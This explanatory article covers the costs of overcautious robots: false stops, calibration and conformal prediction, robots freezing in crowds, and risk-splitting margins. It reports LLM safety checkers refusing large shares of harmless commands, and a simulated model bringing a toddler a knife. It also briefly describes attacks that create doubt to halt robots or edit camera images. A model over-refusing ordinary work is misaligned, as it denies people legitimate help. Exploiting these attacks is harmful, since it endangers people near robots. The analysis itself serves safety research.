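# The costs of overcautious robots: freezing, too many requests for help, and attacks that exploit caution

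## What does it mean for a robot to treat doubt as danger?

An overcautious robot stops, refuses a task or calls for help when nothing dangerous is present. The problem affects robots that work among people and check their own plans before they move, such as household humanoids, warehouse carts and driverless taxis. The data from their cameras and other sensors is always partly uncertain, and designers often program them to assume danger when the data is unclear. This prevents some accidents, but it also makes robots stop and wait in front of harmless objects, such as folded blankets.

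For decades, robot safety mostly meant avoiding collisions, falls and excessive force. Engineers could write down the unsafe physical states and compute whether a movement would enter one. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that general-purpose robots also face hazards that depend on meaning, such as handing uncut blueberries to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater. Geometry alone does not reveal these hazards, so a learned model has to judge them, and its judgments come with varying degrees of doubt.

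### From a camera image to a decision

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected a general vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to a humanoid's library of ready-made skills, including walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view when it started.

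Suppose a robot of this type receives the instruction "bring me my tea", and something low and rounded is lying on the living-room rug. An object detector, which is a neural network trained to find and name things, draws a box around the shape and gives each possible name a confidence score, with 0.62 for "blanket" and 0.30 for "child". A language model receives the detections and the instruction as text and writes a plan to pick up the mug, cross the rug, and put the mug on the side table.

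The safety checker is the software that approves, blocks or questions a planned action before the robot carries it out. Its rule here might be that hot drinks stay a metre away from children. The rule is clear, but the checker cannot determine whether it applies. It can let the robot act, make it stop, or send a help request, which asks a person for information or approval before the robot continues.

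*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks commands before a robot carries them out. A language model first lists the hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person served. It is told to flag unknown facts about that person rather than presume them harmless. Fixed logic then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, asks a question if a critical fact is missing or the hazard is not in SafeGate's library of known hazards, and otherwise lets the command proceed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a robot to call a person. The instruction may be ambiguous, which a short answer resolves, or none of the robot's candidate movements would work, so someone has to correct the movement itself.

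### False stops and missed hazards

A false stop is a halt or refusal when there was no hazard, as when the shape was a blanket and the tea went cold for nothing. A missed hazard is a real danger that the safety checker let through, such as a child it took for a blanket. The designer trades one error against the other by moving a threshold, the score at which the checker starts to treat a possible child as a child. Here are eight invented scenes under three threshold settings.

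| What was on the rug | Score for "child" | Stop at 0.50 or more | Stop at 0.15 or more | Stop at 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in full view | 0.92 | correct stop | correct stop | correct stop |
| Large doll | 0.71 | false stop | false stop | false stop |
| Child seen from behind | 0.55 | correct stop | correct stop | correct stop |
| Blanket | 0.30 | goes on | false stop | false stop |
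| Child half behind a chair | 0.22 | missed hazard | correct stop | correct stop |
| Dog bed | 0.18 | goes on | false stop | false stop |
| Cushion | 0.08 | goes on | goes on | false stop |
| Child in deep shadow | 0.05 | missed hazard | missed hazard | correct stop |
| Total | | 1 false stop, 2 missed hazards | 3 false stops, 1 missed hazard | 4 false stops, 0 missed hazards |

At the lowest threshold, the robot endangers nobody but never crosses the rug. No threshold works well, because the detector's scores do not separate children from bedding, and changing the threshold adds no information. The robot can get the information it needs to tell them apart from a better detector, a second look or a person's answer.

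Obi and colleagues counted both errors for five checkers, on 83 safe and 100 unsafe commands. If a checker asked a question, they counted the command as blocked, because the task does not run until someone replies. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, used only a prompt. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that test commands against explicit constraints and cannot ask questions.

| Checker | Safe commands blocked (of 83) | Of these, blocked by a question | Unsafe commands allowed (of 100) |
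|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 66 | 0 |
| SELP | 12 | cannot ask | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 21 | cannot ask | 39 |

The two general models let nothing dangerous through, but one held up about half of the harmless commands and the other nearly nine-tenths, including requests as plain as fetching a towel from a shelf. SafeGate's results suggest that a better-informed checker can reduce both kinds of error together. They call for some caution, because SafeGate's developers also supplied the benchmark and wrote the first version of the hazard library. And when ambiguous commands called for a question, SafeGate asked one in only 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. It may interrupt less partly because it doesn't ask some questions that it should.

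### What a confidence score measures

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions scored 0.8 are correct. When conditions change, the scores often become too high or too low. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) focuses mainly on scores that are too high, which are the dangerous ones for a robot.

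A confidence score can also measure something other than what the designer intended. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) describes a simulation in which a growing wall of other items hid a named grocery item. The share of scenes in which the camera could see the target fell from 100% to 12%. The average confidence of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, stayed near 0.40 throughout, because the detector was responding to similar items beside the target. A robot that looks again only when this score drops would almost never do so. The confidence of OWLv2, another detector in the same tests, did fall as the target disappeared, so not every detector has this problem.

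Low confidence also does not mean high danger. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) analyses robot runs in which the lowest detection confidence in a planning cycle accounted for 9% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle accounted for 37%. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a half-hidden object, which may be harmless clutter in a warehouse aisle but a pedestrian at a crossing. A checker that reacts only to doubt treats both cases the same way.

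### How conformal prediction turns scores into a decision

Calibration can repair some of this by adjusting scores or thresholds on labelled examples so that stated error rates match observed ones. Conformal prediction is a calibration method that returns a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard version in four steps.

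1. Collect *n* calibration cases that the model never saw in training, and label each with the true answer. For the tea robot these are pictures of things on rugs, with a note of what each thing was.
2. Give each case a misfit score for how badly the true answer fits the model's output. A simple choice is one minus the confidence in the true answer. If the model put 0.7 on "blanket" and it was a blanket, the misfit is 0.3.
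3. Choose an error rate ε, the share of cases in which the set may omit the right answer. Sort the misfit scores from small to large and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value, a quantile of the scores, is the threshold.
4. For a new picture, keep every answer whose misfit is no larger than the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

With 19 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest misfit score. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.20. For the shape on the rug, it keeps both "blanket" at 0.62 and "child" at 0.30, so it asks. If "blanket" had scored 0.93 and every other answer close to zero, the set would hold one harmless answer and the robot would act. If the set held only "child", the robot would stop. *Robots That Ask For Help*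 (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a household planner that asks whenever more than one option remains. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses the same rank formula to set how large a region to allow around each predicted joint position of a person near the robot.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Eighteen of those places are at or below the threshold, so the score has a 90% chance of falling there.

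By the same arithmetic, a stricter promise makes the prediction sets larger. At ε = 0.05 the rank is 19, so the worst of the 19 calibration cases sets the threshold. At ε = 0.04 the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer and the robot asks for help every time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees that, on average across cases, its sets of possible answers include the correct one at least as often as a chosen rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this guarantee for exchangeable cases, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The guarantee holds even when the model is poor, though the sets are then too large to be useful.

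The average is also over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage with any single set can be lower. The distribution that Angelopoulos and Bates give implies that, for a nominal 90%, about one in twelve sets of 19 cases would leave the true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee does not apply to any particular scene. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people are in group A and 10% in group B. A method that always covers the right answer for A and never for B has 90% coverage. A household robot could likewise be right about every well-lit room and wrong about every dark one. Calibrating each group separately helps if the designer knows the groups in advance, but it is impossible in general to guarantee coverage for every individual input.

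The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested this on road images in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), using conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of objects a detector misses. With the limit set at 20%, a detector whose threshold was calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

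What a robot does now affects what it sees next, so its successive decisions are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by its worst step. Turning coverage into a guarantee about finished tasks also requires assuming, as Ren and colleagues state explicitly, that the person who answers the robot answers correctly.

### Why designers lean towards pessimism, and what it costs

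An injury is far worse than a delay. Taylor and colleagues express this difference as λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a detection is real with probability *p*, the expected loss is λ*p* from ignoring it and 1 − *p* from reacting to it. The robot should therefore react whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). This cut-off is 50% when λ = 1 and 1% when λ = 99. Few people would consider a scalded child only 99 times as bad as a cold cup of tea, so the cut-off should be even lower when a child could be scalded. By this reasoning, a robot should stop for shapes that are almost certainly blankets, provided that *p* is a calibrated probability.

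Too little caution is also dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in charge of a simulated household robot. The models nearly always behaved safely when given the same situations as text, but one of the smaller ones, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home.

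Engineers therefore write rules that assume the worst when information is missing. In the humanoid system of *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a disconnected camera triggers a protective stop. The software in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* kept the 89 of 973 detections that arrived without a usable score and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have left out real obstacles. Each rule is sensible by itself, but Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that the caution adds up when every module applies its own strictest criterion. Two independent checkers that each stop one harmless action in ten will together stop almost one in five.

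Stopping is not always the safe choice. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule banning all hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. It would be safer for the robot to slow down, keep more distance from the child and set the pan down farther away.

The formula with λ also treats every false alarm as the same small, separate delay. In use, the delays add up, and one result is that the robot gets less work done. In an office map with simulated sensor faults, Kumar and colleagues found that fixed conformal safety margins raised the share of successful trips from 82% to 89% but made the average trip 13% longer. Margins that adapted to the surroundings gave a higher success rate and shorter trips than the fixed ones, so some of the added trip length was avoidable. In the extreme case, the robot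 freezes, meaning that it stays still or makes useless movements because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe.

Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too readily can overwhelm operators and add delay. A checker that questions half of all harmless commands, as GPT-4o did, would need someone available almost constantly.

A robot that halts when in doubt is also exposed to attack, because anyone who can create doubt can halt it. Security researchers call this denial of service, an attack that makes a system stop working rather than do something harmful. Sinha and colleagues describe attackers who edit warning signs out of a robot's camera images to lure it into a hazardous area. Someone with that access could just as easily add a sign to make the robot stop. If the robot stops whenever its camera disconnects, an attacker could also halt it by pulling out the cable.

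## Why do cautious robots freeze?

A robot usually freezes in a crowd because its planner treats people as moving obstacles that will not react to it, as Trautman and Krause argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). People cross the same crowd without trouble, so a safe path usually exists. A robot can also freeze among furniture and other things that cannot step aside, because many small uncertainties add up until no gap looks wide enough.

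### How forecasts fill the free space

The planners that Trautman and Krause criticised first forecast where each person would go, then looked for a robot path that avoided all the forecasts. A common forecasting tool, the Kalman filter, estimates a person's position and speed from noisy measurements and projects them forward. Until a new measurement arrives, each projected step adds uncertainty because the person might speed up, slow down or turn, so the forecast is a region that grows with time.

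Some invented numbers show how fast this happens. Suppose the robot knows a person's position with a standard deviation of 0.10 m and their velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, in each direction. The region with a 95% chance of containing the person then covers about 2 m² after one second, 7 m² after two and 15 m² after three. Roboticists call this rapid growth an uncertainty explosion. In a room of 20 m², five people could together block most of the floor within two seconds. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s needs 20 seconds to cross six metres, so it finds no clear path.

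A robot can limit the growth of its uncertainty by taking new measurements as it moves. In a driving example from *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), uncertainty about another car's speed grew steadily when the planner fixed its whole path in advance, but levelled off when the planner took new measurements and replanned. Some earlier crowd planners relied on this effect and held the spread of each forecast at the level of the measurement noise, since the robot would see people again before it reached them. Other researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Neither remedy cured freezing, which suggests that spreading forecasts are not its real cause.

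### Why perfect forecasts do not open a path

Trautman and Krause argued that neither remedy would work in a dense crowd. Suppose a row of people is walking towards the robot, shoulder to shoulder, with gaps too narrow for it to pass. Even if the planner correctly predicts that each of them will carry straight on, it finds no way through, so it sends the robot on a long detour or stops it. In reality, people who see someone coming step aside a little and open a gap.

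Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, gives the general argument.

1. Give every robot path a cost that rises with its length and with any collisions.
2. Suppose the planner knows exactly where every person will walk, and that these paths stay the same whatever the robot does.
3. Add more people to the same floor. They take up more of the free space, so the cost of even the best robot path rises.
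4. Now take away the perfect knowledge. The planner has to choose before it knows what people will do, so on average it cannot do better than before.

In symbols, let *c*(*r*, *f*) be the cost of robot path *r* when the people take paths *f*, and let E stand for the average over everything they might do. Then

min over *r* of E[*c*(*r*, *f*)] ≥ E[min over *r* of *c*(*r*, *f*)].

The left side is the cost of the best path chosen under uncertainty, and the right side is the average cost for a planner given the future in advance. If the right side is too high, more precise forecasts of individuals cannot help.

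This argument depends on the assumption that people's paths stay fixed whatever the robot does. Its "perfect" forecast shows how the crowd would move if the robot weren't there. The argument would not apply to a forecast that included each person's reaction to the robot, which is the remedy Trautman and Krause proposed. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) starts from the same observation, that people in a dense crowd adapt their paths to those around them. Experiments were needed to find out whether they would do the same for a machine.

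### Planning for people who make room

To account for people's reactions to the robot, Trautman and Krause forecast the robot and the people together, as if the robot were one more pedestrian. They called the model interacting Gaussian processes, or IGP. The simplest approach is to assume that everyone gives way to the robot, but Trautman rejected it because the robot would behave as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it a nuisance and possibly a danger.

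A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Here each curve is a path that someone might walk, and recordings of real pedestrians determine which shapes are likely. Number the robot 0 and the people 1 to *n*. Let *f*₀, …, *f*ₙ be their future paths and *z*₀, …, *z*ₙ their measured positions so far, with *z* standing for all the measurements together. The joint forecast is

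*p*(*f*₀, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) × *ψ*(*f*₀, …, *f*ₙ) × *p*(*f*₀ | *z*₀) × … × *p*(*f*ₙ | *z*ₙ).

Each factor *p*(*f*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ) is an individual forecast, which ignores everyone else. The function *ψ* couples them by lowering the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. *Z* rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The coupling function is

*ψ* = the product, over all pairs *i*, *j* and all future times *t*, of [1 − *α* exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ(*t*)² / 2*h*²)],

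where *d*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is the distance between *i* and *j* at time *t*. The parameter *h* sets how much room they keep, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* = 0.99, the bracket equals 0.01 when two of them stand on the same spot, 0.40 when they are *h* apart and 0.87 at twice that distance. Trautman set *h* to the closest approach he had seen between two walking pedestrians.

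The planner can't compute an exact solution, so it uses samples. It draws one possible path for the robot and one for each person from the individual forecasts, and weights the combination by *ψ*. After many draws, it estimates the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination. The planner then repeats the process with new measurements. A nearly straight robot path past two people who each move slightly aside can now score better than a long detour past people who don't move. If someone keeps walking toward the robot, the new measurements outweigh the expectation that they will yield, and the robot goes round them.

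*Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) interprets the spread in the forecast of a person's path as flexibility, meaning willingness to compromise about their route, so the same uncertainty that blocked the robot before now helps it. This interpretation is mathematically convenient but questionable as a description of people. A forecast may be uncertain only because the robot has hardly seen the person, which is no evidence that they will step aside. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility "impoverished".

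Trautman first tested IGP on video of a crowded university doorway in Zurich. For each of ten crossings, he gave IGP and a planner that ignored people's reactions the start and destination of a real pedestrian. The pedestrians' own paths averaged 378 pixels, IGP's averaged 370, and the other planner's averaged 403. But the people in the video had already made room for the real pedestrian and could not respond to a simulated robot. The test therefore showed that IGP could anticipate a gap, but it did not show that people would make room for a robot.

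### The dining-hall study

Trautman ran a wheeled robot through the lunchtime crowd in Caltech's Chandler dining hall for about three months. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 runs out of about 800 attempts. The robot had to travel six metres through a 20 m² area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Customers had no instructions, although there were signs about the robot at the doors. The first version was almost invisible in a crowd, so the team gave it a rough human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

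The study compared five ways of driving the robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but each planner received tracking data for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

- The **noncooperative planner** forecast each person's path from where people in the hall usually went, and ignored their reactions to the robot.
- **IGP** used the joint model, with a single known destination for each person.
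- **Multi-goal IGP** added uncertainty about which food counter a person was heading for and when they would get there.
- The **reactive planner** drove straight towards the goal and changed only its speed, choosing the fastest one that looked safe for the next half second.
- **Human drivers** steered the robot by remote control.

In the thesis, a run counted as unsafe if the operator had to halt it because a collision looked imminent, whether or not one happened. He pressed the emergency stop if the robot came within a metre of a person and neither seemed to be avoiding a collision. The same rule applied to walls and other objects.

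The noncooperative planner also happened to be run in denser crowds than the others, which exaggerates its disadvantage. The last column below corrects for this by using the published counts to calculate each planner's failure rate in each density band, then weighting those rates by the share of the noncooperative planner's runs in that band.

| Driver | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share at equal density |
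|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 80 (63%) | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 25 (28%) | 42% |
| Multi-goal IGP | 108 | 21 (19%) | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | none, by design | none |
| Human drivers | 85 | none | none |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe 3.3 times as often as multi-goal IGP. After the correction, the ratio is about 2, which is still a large difference, although some density bands contain only a handful of runs.

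These failures show that too much caution can be dangerous. The noncooperative planner searched for a way around the crowd and sent the robot slowly along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid hitting them. The cooperative planners drove it through the middle, where people made room. An uncertainty explosion cannot explain the difference, because the noncooperative planner used only the most probable path for each person, with no spread. Better forecasts cannot explain it either, because plain IGP had a cruder model of where people were going than the noncooperative planner did and was still safer.

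The reactive planner never endangered anyone, but it froze when the density rose above 0.55 people per square metre. It stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out. Its travel time rose faster and faster with density, while the times of the other planners and the human drivers rose roughly in proportion. At most densities, multi-goal IGP was nearly as fast as a human driver. The noncooperative planner was also reasonably fast when it finished, but it mostly finished when the crowd had left it an open lane.

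Above about 0.8 people per square metre, when customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, every autonomous planner that tried to keep moving failed in most runs, including those that modelled cooperation. Multi-goal IGP had only five runs in the two densest bands, and all five were unsafe. The paper's main claim is that it performed comparably with human drivers near one person per square metre, but this can apply only to travel times, since the human drivers never needed an emergency stop.

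The study has other weaknesses. Trautman, who designed the planners, walked within a few metres of the robot in every run. He decided when to stop it, and he knew which planner was controlling it. His presence may have made people give way more readily. He tried to behave the same way each time, but a blind test would have been stronger evidence.

### How far later work agrees

Most later researchers accept the diagnosis for dense crowds. *SICNav* (2023) criticises planners that separate forecasting from planning, because they overlook the robot's ability to get pedestrians to cooperate. *TASC* (2026) still attributes freezing to robots lacking a model of how people make room. Trautman and Patel report that several independent studies reproduced the problem.

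The 2010 paper's stronger claim, that uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing, has less support. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls the uncertainty explosion "one culprit", though it also says that perfect forecasts of individuals would not be enough. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Trautman co-wrote, connects the two causes. A planner that ignores how people respond to one another overestimates how uncertain the crowd's movement is, so it wrongly finds no path. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) gives much the same explanation. On this view, uncertainty is often the immediate reason a robot stops, but it is so high because the planner ignores those responses.

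In a laboratory test, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, gave a self-balancing robot two kinds of forecast. One came from S-GAN, a neural network that predicts the movements of people and robot jointly. The other assumed that each person keeps their current speed and direction. When three people and the robot crossed a small room, the average forecast error was 0.26 m with the network and 0.39 m with the simple rule, yet the robot was no safer or faster with the network. This supports Trautman and Krause's view that accurate forecasts matter less than one would expect, and shows that modelling interaction does not automatically help. However, three people in 16 m² is a much lower density than those at which the dining-hall robot had trouble.

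Poor perception alone can also leave a robot stuck. *CoopUQ* (2026) describes a robot among dense, randomly moving pedestrians that braked late and could become stuck because it saw too little and misjudged the obstacles. When several robots shared what they saw, their forecasts improved, and they slowed down earlier and steered around the obstacles.

Planning for cooperation is also risky, because people don't always cooperate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes two options. A planner can prepare for the worst movement people could physically make, which requires no model of their behaviour but is known to cause freezing in dense crowds. Or it can model their reactions and move efficiently, but then anyone who behaves in a way the model doesn't predict may invalidate its collision checks. According to Trautman's *Sparse Interacting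 Gaussian Processes* (2017), a robot is too timid if it underestimates cooperation and too aggressive if it overestimates it.

Simulations are a poor guide to where the balance lies, because simulated pedestrians tend to yield too easily. A sampling version of IGP had no collisions in one crowd simulator, but Trautman and Patel found it unsafe in 17% of runs against recordings of real people. Recorded people cannot react at all, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Studies are also hard to compare because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities.

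There is good evidence that robots freeze in dense crowds when they ignore people's reactions to them, and that more precise forecasts of individuals will not fix this. Newer crowd planners try to account for those reactions or avoid places where the robot might get stuck, but *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, still describes freezing as an ongoing challenge. The 2010 argument also applies only to obstacles that can move aside, so modeling cooperation will not help a robot blocked by a chair.

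### How small doubts add up among objects

A robot in a cluttered storeroom might have 20 harmless objects in view. If its safety checker has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each object, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. So 64% of such scenes trigger at least one false alarm, even though the checker judges 95% of the objects correctly. With 14 objects, the figure is just over half.

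A robot that halts for any false alarm, even one about an object outside its path, will stop in most rooms. To keep false alarms to 5% of scenes, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per object, roughly a twentieth of the original. If the designer achieves that by raising the alarm threshold, the checker will miss more real hazards.

The share of scenes with a false alarm depends on the assumption that the alarms are independent. If a single cause such as glare set off all 20 alarms together, only 5% of scenes would have any false alarm, but in those scenes the robot would detect danger everywhere. The average would be one false alarm per scene in both cases.

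Uncertainty about position adds up in a similar way. Many planners limit the chance of hitting anything along the route to, say, 5%. The chance of hitting at least one object is never greater than the sum of the chances of hitting each one, so a designer can stay within the limit by dividing the 5% among the objects. If 20 objects share it equally, the limit for each is 0.25%.

The planner then converts each share into a safety margin, the extra distance the robot keeps from the object's estimated edge. Suppose the error in that estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Only errors towards the robot matter. An error exceeds 1.64 standard deviations in that direction 5% of the time, so a risk of 5% requires a margin of 0.16 m. A risk of 0.25% requires 2.81 standard deviations, or 0.28 m.

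The robot, which is 0.5 m wide, approaches a 0.9 m gap between two shelves. To fit through, it needs its own width plus a margin on each side.

| How the planner divides the 5% | Risk per check | Margin on each side | Gap the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division: the full 5% for each object | 5% | 0.16 m | 0.83 m |
| Equally over 20 objects | 0.25% | 0.28 m | 1.06 m |
| Equally over 20 objects and 10 time steps | 0.025% | 0.35 m | 1.20 m |

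The robot fits through with the smaller margin but not with the equal split. The only difference is that the planner has taken 18 other objects into account, some of them perhaps on the far side of the room. If it also checks each object at ten moments along the path, it must divide the 5% among 200 checks, and the required gap grows to 1.20 m. Someone could exploit this to block a lane by leaving a few harmless objects beside it.

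### When the equal split is too strict

Designers like an equal split because it keeps the risk within the limit however the errors are related. But it often keeps the real risk far below the limit, so the robot rejects paths whose real risk is within the limit.

The robot could drive through the gap between the shelves if the planner split the permitted risk unevenly, giving most of it to the few objects close to the path, at least when the planner checks a single moment. In the middle of the gap, the robot has 0.20 m to spare on each side, which is two standard deviations. The chance of an error that large is 2.3% for each shelf, or 4.6% for both, which is below the 5% limit. Dividing the remaining 0.45% among the other 18 objects requires a margin of 0.35 m from each, and most of them are much farther away than that.

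Shared errors also make the equal split too strict. If the robot knows the objects' relative positions exactly and errs only in estimating its own position, all 20 objects appear shifted by the same amount. When they stand in a line along one side of the path, the robot either clears them all or hits the ones nearest to its path. The total risk is therefore just the risk of hitting the nearest object, and a margin of 0.16 m is enough for the whole line. If the 20 errors are independent, the exact allowance per object is 0.256% instead of 0.25%, which reduces the margin by less than a millimetre.

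The same reasoning applies to the ten time steps. A shelf does not move, so if the robot measures it once, the error is the same at every step. The ten steps are therefore not ten separate chances of misplacing the shelf, and the margin can stay at 0.28 m. If the robot measures the shelf again at each step and the errors are independent, averaging the ten measurements reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 m to about 0.03 m. Moving people are different because each step gives them a new chance to turn.

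A designer who wants these savings has to know which errors the objects share. Suppose the planner treats the error as common to all 20 objects in the line and keeps only 0.16 m from each. If the errors are in fact independent, the chance of hitting at least one object is 64% instead of 5%.

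## Can a frozen robot move again and keep its safety guarantee?

Newer planners get robots through simulated crowds in which older cautious planners stall or run out of time, but usually with a weaker safety guarantee. Many guarantee only that the safety margins will be wide enough on average over a long run, and some have no guarantee. The strongest guarantees hold for a single run with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and only while conditions resemble those in the calibration data.

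One way to prevent freezing is to model how people make room for the robot, as in the previous section. Most of the remedies below keep ordinary forecasts of individual people's movements and change how the planner handles the uncertainty in those forecasts. Frozone (2020), an early example, identified the pedestrians whose walking direction might trap the robot, predicted where they would be a moment later, and steered the robot around the smallest convex shape containing those positions. *CoMet* (2021) describes Frozone as conservative and unsuitable for crowds above one person per square metre, where freezing is most likely.

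### Margins that follow recent errors

A planner can surround each forecast position with a safety margin wide enough to cover the usual forecast error. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) sets these margins from recorded movements before the robot starts. Its guarantee covers the whole run, but the planner has to divide the permitted error among the time steps, as with the shelves in the previous section. This can make the margins too wide. The margins can also be wrong if people behave differently near the robot than they did in the recordings, for instance by stopping when it comes close.

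Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, let the margin change during the run. At each step the planner compares where a person is with where it had forecast them to be. It then updates a working error rate, ε*ₜ*:

ε*ₜ*₊₁ = ε*ₜ* + *γ*(ε − *mₜ*).

Here ε is the target error rate, and *mₜ* is 1 if the latest forecast error was larger than the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The learning rate *γ* sets how fast the rule reacts. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the new margin is the error at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε*ₜ*₊₁)⌉ among the last *n* errors.

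Suppose ε = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and the planner keeps the last 30 errors. The margin starts at the 28th smallest error. One miss lowers the working rate to 0.055 and raises the margin to the largest of the 30. A second miss in a row lowers the rate to 0.01. The margin would then have to be the 31st smallest of 30 errors, which makes it infinite, so Dixit and colleagues cap it at the largest physically possible error, given how fast the other object can accelerate. Each step without a miss raises the working rate by only 0.005, so the margin stays at the cap for five more steps. The rule therefore lets a robot pass close to people who are easy to predict, but two misses in a row can freeze it again.

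Dixit and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At a target error rate of 2.5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which its planner found a solution. Its closest distance to the frisbee was, on average, about a fifth of the distance with an earlier method that also made no assumption about the shape of the errors, so it wasted much less space. But the planner found a solution in only 83.8% of runs, compared with 87.4% for the earlier method and 97.1% for a planner using a Kalman filter. They attribute the lower rate to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high.

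### What a long-run average allows

The adaptive rule limits the share of misses over *T* steps to ε + (ε₀ + *γ*)/(*γT*), where ε₀ is the working rate at the start. With the numbers above, the second term is 3/*T*. Over ten minutes at 20 steps per second, that term is nearly zero and the limit is about 10%, or 1,200 missed steps out of 12,000. The theorem does not determine when the misses occur.

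An encounter with one person might last two seconds, or 40 steps. The limit for those steps alone is 10% plus 3/40, or 17.5%, which allows seven misses. Most misses do no harm, because the person is far away or strays in another direction. But if the robot is already close, one miss may cause a collision.

The rule also reacts to a surprise only after it has happened. If everyone has stood still for two seconds, all 30 stored errors are small, so the margin is small when somebody starts moving. The delay is longer for forecasts further ahead, because the planner cannot check a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed. The theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead.

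To derive a safety guarantee from coverage, Dixit and colleagues must also assume that the planner finds a solution at every step. It failed to do so in 16% to 19% of their simulated runs, so the guarantee did not apply to those runs.

Two later methods give stronger guarantees for a single run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines the adaptive rule with calibration on whole recorded runs. With a chosen probability, the combined method limits the share of missed steps in a new run like those, though it still permits some misses. The margin is widest at the start, when the robot has little data, and in one case study this made the robot begin its safety manoeuvre early enough to avoid a collision.

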